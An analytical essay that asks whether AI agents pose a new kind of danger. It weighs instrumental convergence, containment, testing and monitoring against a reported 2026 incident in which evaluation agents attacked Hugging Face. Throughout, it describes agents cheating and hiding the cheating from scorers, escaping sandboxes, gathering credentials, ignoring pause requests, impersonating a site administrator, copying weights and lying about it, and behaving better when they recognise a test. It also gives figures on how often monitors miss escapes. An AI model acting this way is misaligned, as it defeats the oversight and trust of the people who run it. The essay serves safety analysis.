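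The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, while most people file a tax return for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an agent's aims kinder.

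Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point about survival with a joke that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His lecture slides turn it into a short proof, concluding that the robot must disable its off-switch. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on agents that resist being turned off, lists other ways software could resist, including making threats and copying itself to new servers.

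Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned mostly about imaginary machines, whereas Yoshua Bengio starts from how companies train real ones. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he explains that developers train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for actions that succeed. After training, the model still acts as if it will be rewarded. He says that such a system "seeks" things only as a plant seeks sunlight, and that the argument does not require consciousness. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. Nobody has to give a model the goal of survival, because staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal, and the human writing it imitates is full of self-preservation. In another essay, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he called the year's incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control.

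Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose precisely what the systems will pursue. They conclude that a superintelligent system would have aims nobody intended and would use up what people need to live. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue*, Soares says the July attacks showed agents willing to "grab useful resources", in this case internet access. He expects agents to take energy and computing power later, but adds, "We're not there yet".

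### People have always guarded against planners

Wiener himself compared controlling machines to controlling slaves. Slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also entirely obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome had ended up directing their masters. Wiener called slavery cruel, and his comparison concerns only control. The comparison supports the main objection to the argument from goals, which is that societies have always faced opponents who plan and have learned to deal with them.

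Part of a spy's job is to study the people trying to catch spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, worked in counterintelligence. The FBI once asked him to help look for a traitor who was Hanssen himself, and he repeatedly searched the bureau's computer files for his own name. Agencies restrain spies by vetting staff, giving each person only the secrets the job requires, and threatening long prison sentences. They also recruit informers on the other side. The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for Moscow's file on him.

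Prisoners have time to study their guards' routine. In 1962 three men left Alcatraz through holes they had dug in their cell walls, with dummy heads in their beds to fool the guards who counted them at night. Walls and head counts keep most prisoners in, and so does the prospect of release, which an escape would delay. A fugitive also needs food, shelter and usually friends, any of which can lead the police to him.

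Dishonest insiders already have access to the systems they abuse. Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a London bank, in 1995 with hidden losses of more than £800 million. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. Banks try to keep those jobs separate, and many make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks off in a row, because someone often has to be there every day to cover up a fraud.

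Dangerous animals can look for a way out, and the threat of prison does not deter them, so keepers rely on barriers that the species cannot get past. In 2007 a tiger at San Francisco Zoo got over a wall about 3.8 metres high, below the recommended height of about 5 metres, and killed a visitor. The zoo could be fairly confident that a higher wall would work, because tigers' jumping ability does not increase from year to year.

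Companies are the closest precedent, because people create them to pursue objectives and they can outlive their founders. They also look for gaps in the rules. A complaint usually credited to the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow is that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. Governments restrain companies with fines, licences and lawsuits, and competitors restrain them too. A company also acts through employees, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. After Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, an American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison.

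These cases show that opponents that plan existed before AI. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI passes the mechanism test, because that test compares AI with earlier technologies, and spies and tigers are not technologies. A homing torpedo is a technology that pursues a target, but it steers by rules that its designers wrote. A company could loosely count as a technology, but people do its planning. In the attack on Hugging Face, software chose the target and worked out the steps, and no employee had to agree to any of them.

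### How an AI opponent differs

An AI agent arguably has several advantages that no prisoner ever had, so a defender of the old methods who accepts all this may still be wrong to treat it as one more clever prisoner. The evidence from 2026 supports some of these advantages much better than others.

A developer can start thousands of copies of a capable model in an afternoon, as OpenAI did in July, while nobody can copy a good spy. Models have themselves copied weights to machines they had broken into, but only in experiments where researchers told them to. Copying also helps the people trying to contain the models. Anthropic could rerun one of its incidents under different conditions, which no security service could do with Hanssen.

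The claim about speed is well supported, since Hugging Face described tens of thousands of automated actions in a weekend. Wiener had warned that people might not know when to turn off a fast machine until it was too late. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense their bodies' position. The comparison fits OpenAI closely, since it could have stopped its agents at any moment but did not know what they were doing. For the same reason, the attack does not show that agents can act too fast for attentive defenders to stop them.

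Human conspirators have to trust one another, and many plots fail because somebody talks. OpenAI's agents joined a shared project within hours and rarely questioned who was giving the orders. According to OpenAI, one agent paused because its instructions covered the exercise but not Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. But some agents ignored requests to pause, others called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop private data from being transferred. The evidence suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale without a human organiser, but not reliably.

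An agent that will stop running in a few hours has no career or freedom to lose, but the prospect of a penalty can still affect what it does. The agents in July expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, and this expectation shaped most of what they did. They spent days looking for ways to hide the cheating, much as Leeson hid his losses from auditors. No incident has tested whether an AI agent would hold back because its developer might retrain or delete it, so there is too little evidence to claim that agents cannot be deterred or to rely on deterring them.

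AI agents leave a written record of their reasoning, which looks like better evidence of motive than the bank account that often gives away a spy's. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their actions. In the cases they saw, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes their motives easier to read than Hanssen's were, at least for now. But Anthropic had already found that a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. There would be less need for such investigations if written reasoning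 were enough to establish motive.

The last advantage would matter most, but it is still largely a projection. An agent might become so much more skilled than its guards that they could not understand its methods even afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper that Russell co-wrote, suggests that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go. OpenAI's agents found flaws that its staff had missed, but the staff could understand those flaws once they saw them, and several of the agents' successes depended on passwords that people had left exposed. The agents sometimes outwitted the staff, as human prisoners sometimes outwit guards, but they did not show far greater skill.

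### Do today's agents have goals beyond a task?

The first premise is easy to accept for an agent trying to finish an exercise. The larger fears depend on an agent that still pursues a goal after the exercise is over. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, doubts that July's agents were like that. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the system followed the goal it was given in an unexpected way and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He saw no sign that it had pretended to pursue one goal while pursuing another.

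According to OpenAI's later account, however, some agents stopped reasoning about how to complete their own exercises and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had started with a hacking challenge and had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes such behaviour in terms of what an AI trained to succeed at tasks might come to pursue all at once: success at the current task, the kinds of action that worked before, and capabilities that make it more successful in general. There is some evidence that AIs come to favour actions that worked before. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this. Nolan adds that METR found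 GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. The tendency appears in many different tasks, so it is more than a response to one badly built exercise.

The agents' behavior may still reflect something much weaker than an ambition. When OpenAI ran similar exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell in some cases more than a hundredfold. An agent determined to escape would be unlikely to lose interest because its instructions had changed. The evidence fits habits that depend heavily on the setting better than it fits a lasting goal that the agents carried from one task to the next.

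### Would escaping help?

Even an agent with a firm goal has no reason to escape unless escape would serve that goal. Bostrom limits his argument about survival to goals that extend some way into the future, but the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the usual argument still claims too much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather power would only delay the delivery.

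Gallow tests the idea by asking which choices an AI would probably make if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be slightly biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards survival or gathering resources as such, and concludes that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best.

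Gallow's result is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence logically implies a struggle for survival. It is less informative about the agents of 2026, because their tendencies were not randomly sampled. OpenAI had trained them to persist and collaborate, and for agents stuck on impossible tasks, getting out was a means to their goal. Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that keep options open, which resembles the credential collecting that OpenAI described, although he warns that having more options is not the same as having power.

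Other critics think the idea borrows too much from living things. Human Progress, a website that champions technological progress, argues that the goals of properly designed AI systems are conditional and controlled from outside, so such systems need not have any ambition to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That may be true of many of the tales, but Omohundro derived his robot's resistance from the goal of playing chess, without assuming any instinct. The Human Progress argument also assumes that AI systems are properly designed, which developers have found difficult to achieve.

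*The Off-Switch Game* examines what a proper design might need. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of gaining her 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets her decide, and she stops the plan only when it is bad, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off-switch alone, because her decision depends on whether the plan is good, which the robot does not know.

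The incentive can disappear if the robot becomes too sure of its plan. If it is 95% confident in the plan and she decides wrongly one time in ten, going ahead is worth 9 points on average and waiting for her decision is worth 8.5, so it should disable the switch. Sometimes that would be right. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off.

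So a system that pursues goals need not resist being switched off. But the robot in the paper aims to serve a person and is uncertain about what she wants. Training a model to pass automatic tests does not obviously produce either that aim or that uncertainty.

### Finishing the job or staying free

An agent that escapes to finish a task has no reason to stay free afterward, while one that seeks to stay free would treat the end of the task as a threat. Both might break out of a sandbox in the same way, so the difference shows mainly in what they do next, such as whether they hide, keep their access or move their weights out of the developer's reach.

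By that standard, the systems in the known cases were trying to finish their tasks. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had got out of a sandbox with no internet connection, but its testers had told it to try. It then found a way to email a researcher about its success, which a system trying to get away would not do. OpenAI's agents worked to keep their access to Hugging Face, but they moved no weights, and their activity fell when Hugging Face's data turned out to contain little about the scorer.

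The agents also did not always protect their own runs. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents recruited others for experiments that sacrificed one agent's exercise for the group, and looked for those with little of their budget left. One recruiter urged an agent to take part because the agent had already spoiled its chance of a pass, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way, some after setting up automatic messages that would report to the board once their runs were over. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, spoke of self-sacrifice in an account of AI "civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the VUB in Brussels, criticised the account as anthropomorphic.

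The behaviour is evidence against a simple survival instinct, but it does not rule out something similar at the level of the group. Bostrom predicted that software agents that can easily copy themselves might place little value on any one copy and would care more about preserving their goal. A guard therefore could not infer from each agent's willingness to end its own run that the whole group would accept being switched off.

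The clearest sign of an AI trying to preserve itself comes from an older, staged test. Apollo Research strongly instructed several models to pursue a goal, then let them discover a threat to that goal. Nolan reports that in one case, Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights to another server and lied about it when questioned. Even in this case, the copying served a goal the testers had supplied.

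The reason an agent escapes affects how developers can prevent it. If agents escape because they are stuck, developers can give them an acceptable way to stop, and OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and saying so. These measures would do little about an agent that wanted to remain free for its own sake. But on a long enough task, the two kinds of agent could differ little. An agent told to keep a website running indefinitely, or to maximise a fund's returns over ten years, has a reason to stay in operation for as long as the job lasts. As companies give agents longer jobs, more agents will meet Bostrom's condition even though nobody built in a wish to survive.

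### Five hazards compared

The table describes AI agents as of 2026. "Worm" in the table means an ordinary worm without a language model, because a worm that has one, like the Toronto worm, is itself an AI agent.

| Property | Reactor | Pathogen | Worm | Human insider | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreads by itself | No, though wind and water carry fallout | Yes | Yes | No | Only in experiments so far |
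| Adapts | No | Yes, by chance mutation over generations | Only in ways its author wrote in | Yes | Yes, within a single run |
| Plans | No | No | No, though its author does | Yes, over years | Yes, over hours or days |
| Anticipates its guards | No | No | Only as far as its author did | Yes | Yes, but sometimes wrongly |
| Can be copied | No; each plant has to be built | Yes, by reproducing | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Yes, by anyone with the weights and enough hardware |
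| Can be deterred | No | No | No, though its author can | Often | Unknown; its developer can |

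## Do the safety methods of older industries still work?

Engineers developed most of their safety methods for hazards that cannot plan, such as reactors, germs and ordinary computer worms. Under the methods test, AI is a new danger only if these methods fail even when people apply them carefully. The July attack alone can't show whether they do, because OpenAI left out some obvious precautions. It is more useful to examine what each method assumes about the hazard and whether AI agents violate that assumption.

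### Several barriers in a row

Defence in depth means using several barriers, so that one failure does not release the hazard. A nuclear plant with fuel tubes, a pressure vessel and a containment building can be much safer than a plant with only one of these barriers, provided they don't all fail together.

Suppose a developer has three barriers around an AI system, and each fails once in 100 trials. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same trial is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured such rates for a real AI system.

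The barriers may not fail independently, however. One discovery, such as an administrator's password, might open all three. If an agent makes that discovery once in 100 trials, the chance of a release is back to one in 100, the same as with a single barrier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even rare shared causes matter. If only one in 100 of a barrier's failures has a cause that also defeats the other two, the chance of a release is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent barriers.

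The calculation so far also assumes a single run. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of a release, the chance of at least one release in 10,000 runs is about 63% (1 minus 0.9999 to the power of 10,000). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July evaluation.

Even the 63% figure holds only if the runs are independent. Identical copies that always made the same choices would all get out or all stay in, so releases would be rarer but far larger. Agents that share notes can build on one another's failed attempts, so the chance of a release may rise from run to run.

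The nuclear industry learned from a fire that a common cause can disable several safety systems at once. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables and set fire to the foam that sealed the gaps. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, because their cables ran close together. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to separate the cables of duplicate systems or protect them from fire.

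OpenAI's package store was a shared weak point of the same kind. The company wanted to keep its agents off the internet and away from one another, and the store undermined both barriers. Monitoring, a third layer of protection, was also weak. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on Codex, its coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. The agents with their hacking filters switched off were therefore among those watched less closely.

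Developers could prevent most of these common-cause failures by giving each barrier its own credentials and building the barriers in different ways. But they can't estimate the risk the way engineers do for fires. The candle that started the Browns Ferry fire was near critical cables by chance, whereas an agent looking for access has a reason to prefer a password that gets it past three barriers. Past rates of common-cause failure are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will find such a password.

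AI monitoring, a newer barrier, may also have a shared weakness. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to watch another, alongside ordinary security monitoring. If the two agents were trained in similar ways, they may have the same blind spots. The AI agents that read transcripts for Wijk and colleagues often slipped into the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which would make a monitor less reliable.

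### Cutting the connection

A software barrier can contain a flaw that nobody has found. Physically disconnecting the system avoids this problem because there is no connection to exploit. This works if the system can do its job without the connection and nobody quietly restores it.

Nuclear plants usually meet the first condition. A control system has to send readings out, but it needs nothing from the internet, so many plants use one-way devices that let data out but not in. The second condition is harder to meet. In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was out of service at the time, and no one was harmed.

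AI test environments have been much more connected than that. OpenAI called its July environment "highly isolated", although it had a route for downloading software. AISI's agents had access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

AISI had a good reason for the connection. A model tested in isolation may perform worse than it would if a criminal used it, so officials who relied on that test could underestimate the model. Isolation makes the test safer but less informative, a trade-off that reactor operators don't face.

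It also takes time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. By then it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs its tests. Two months is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks, though short compared with the shutdowns that follow nuclear accidents.

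Separation is worth its drawbacks in tests of dangerous abilities. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must "prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". Separation is much less practical for the agents that companies sell, because most of them need a connection to be useful.

### Testing something that may recognise a test

Testing before use assumes that a product will behave in service as it did in the test. Volkswagen deliberately sold diesel cars that did not. Their software detected a laboratory emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board, and the company admitted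 the deception in 2015.

Products that behave differently under test existed before AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and for the people responsible. An AI model can learn from its training what tests look like without anyone at the company programming it to, and there is no separate piece of code to remove.

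*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The suspicion was correct, but the figure doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a related model on public sale, an exercise designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line telling it that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.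 This was a few days' work on one exercise, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on a low rate of cheating in tests.

In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined readouts of the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down.

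A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better, whereas one that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more freely. Developers could use the second effect to excuse bad results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI checked this by recreating the July incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they report that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

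The imbalance has already caused a disagreement about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. A regulator would need the answer to know whether the problem had gone away.

One remedy is to train models to act the same way whether or not they think they are being watched. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out Claude's intended character. If the training worked, it wouldn't matter whether a model recognised a test. But the obvious way to check the training is to run a test, and a model on which the training had failed could recognise that test and behave well only while it lasted.

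Regulators dealt with Volkswagen's trick by measuring emissions on the road, which Europe now requires. The equivalent for AI would be to watch agents in real use. This is more dangerous than road-testing a car, because an agent that attacks computers on the open internet has real victims, while a car on a test drive only pollutes a little more than it should. In July, AISI unintentionally came close to running such a test on AI.

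Testers could also read the model's written reasoning, but that is becoming a weaker check. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it out has less need to write down a plan that a monitor could read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

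Testing before use is also based on the assumption that the danger begins with use. A new car can't injure a customer before it leaves the factory, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that examining the final version of a model could not have caught this. Testing earlier would help. So would testing more than once, as Daniel Alabi told Ramesh.

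Diligent testers can run tests earlier and more often, but diligence doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests. A model that is better at spotting tests makes even careful testers' results less reliable. Of the four methods, testing therefore comes closest to failing in the way the methods test requires.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly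 admit an unintentional mistake.

Before July, AI companies were in roughly the position of the airlines in 1974, since OpenAI had seen earlier breakouts that outsiders knew little about. Government testers have had near misses too. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because somebody had misconfigured it. The model went as far as running code on an outside internet service to try to cheat by getting into the institute's testing systems. This set off an alert and did no damage. The Hugging Face attack later also involved an impossible task and an agent that went outside its test environment to get round it, so a shared record of such cases would be worth having.

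Since the autumn, the main new source of such information has been outsiders who work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to industries such as nuclear power and banking. In the first trial, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

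On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

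Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can remove some of the evidence for them. In November, METR published a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence.

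The arrangement does allow public disagreement. In a second report published the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A firm that could silence its assessors would probably have blocked publication of that disagreement.

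OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

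Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but he considers the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Charnock and colleagues want more than either company has offered. They propose continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Companies would have only a narrow right to cut sensitive material, and assessors would say whether a cut affects the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. These terms are sensible and require no new invention.

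Rivalry between AI companies will still limit what they share. A company reveals little to competitors by admitting that a shared password caused a breakout, but it reveals more if the cause lies in how it trained the model.

Near-miss reports about AI also carry a risk that reports about mountains don't, because the hazard itself could learn from them. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a very detailed account of how an agent got out could end up there. Companies can still publish reports if they are careful and share such details privately, as they already do with unrepaired software flaws.

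### Does the defender have to be the abler side?

People who think the old methods are good enough can point to security engineering, a profession that has always faced intelligent opponents. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the system fell into enemy hands. Security engineers still assume that somebody clever is looking for a way in, so they give each program only the access it needs and plan for barriers to fail.

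The security engineer Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that current best practice is already to assume that an AI model will misbehave and try to limit the damage it can do. He warns that a model may misbehave even if it behaved properly in testing. Limiting the damage doesn't rely on testing, which is the method that AI has weakened most. On this reading, AI does not meet the methods test, because the methods exist and people failed to use them in July.

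The other reading is that these methods rest on an unstated assumption that the opponent is no more able than the defender. People have to think of the attacks a barrier must withstand and understand what an alarm means. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit, told Booth that companies should strengthen containment but also prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough". Rescorla himself says that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

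Some older safety methods still work against more capable AI systems, but others become less effective. Physically disconnecting a system from the network still works because the defender doesn't have to guess what the system will do. Withholding access works for the same reason, although an agent may still persuade a person to grant it. Testing and monitoring depend on the defenders' understanding, so they become less effective as the model improves, unless the defenders improve as fast.

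An AISI experiment suggests that monitoring has begun to get less reliable. The institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Even so, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor nearly always caught escapes that required the most complicated actions. Stronger sandboxes probably make escapes easier to detect, because the model has to do more to get out.

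## Can society recover and adapt as it did before?

If monitors miss more escapes as models improve, some agents will get out and people will have to deal with the consequences. Societies have coped with the failures of most dangerous technologies. Trains, aircraft and electric wiring killed people for decades while engineers and regulators learned from the deaths. Under the recovery test, AI is a new kind of danger if a single failure could leave people no chance to learn from it.

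### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case that society can adapt to AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool, think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

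They expect the delay because adoption is slow. Researchers may invent a method in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around many small motors instead of one steam engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which is the ability to change the world. A model may have the skill to transfer money, but it can't move any until a bank gives it access to accounts. If people are careful about what access they give, models can become much more capable without becoming more powerful. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because the agents used their capability to take access that nobody had given them.

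Slow adoption doesn't protect against such an attack either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They had human attackers in mind, but the same is true of an escaped agent. Their answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer it to non-proliferation (stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading) because non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint.

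Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found software flaws at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such adjustments can be painful. In 2000, for example, a 15-year-old in Montreal knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline.

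Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Governments have done little of this so far. The two blame the number of bodies that would have to act together, which gives governments an excuse but is also a weakness in the proposal.

### What they changed after the attack

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now find it plausible that AI agents will shift the advantage from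 defenders to attackers, and they call for urgent action.

These are large concessions, because a society's resilience depends on its institutions acting sensibly, and OpenAI continued its hacking tests despite repeated warnings.

Kapoor and Narayanan still maintain that AI's dangers will develop gradually enough for people to respond. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding their traces. They also think companies will achieve more by spending extra money on controlling agents than on trying to give them better aims.

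The warnings came early, but they help society only if companies pass them on, and the public did not always hear them promptly. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, some of them posed as the site's administrator by using an account name with a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin one. The trick was crude, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the agents' skill. OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before anyone announced it.

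### Failures that allow no second attempt

In November 1982 NASA sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Engineers worked out what had gone wrong, but the lander could no longer receive the correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligent AI would put everyone in NASA's position. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but they will eventually have to rely on the same methods with a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to fix them, whereas NASA could build more landers after a failure.

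If the chance of a permanent failure is 1% every year, the chance of one within fifty years is about 39%. The annual chance of an aircraft crash would fall during that time because investigators learn from each wreck. Nobody gets to investigate a permanent failure, so the only lessons come from near misses and smaller accidents.

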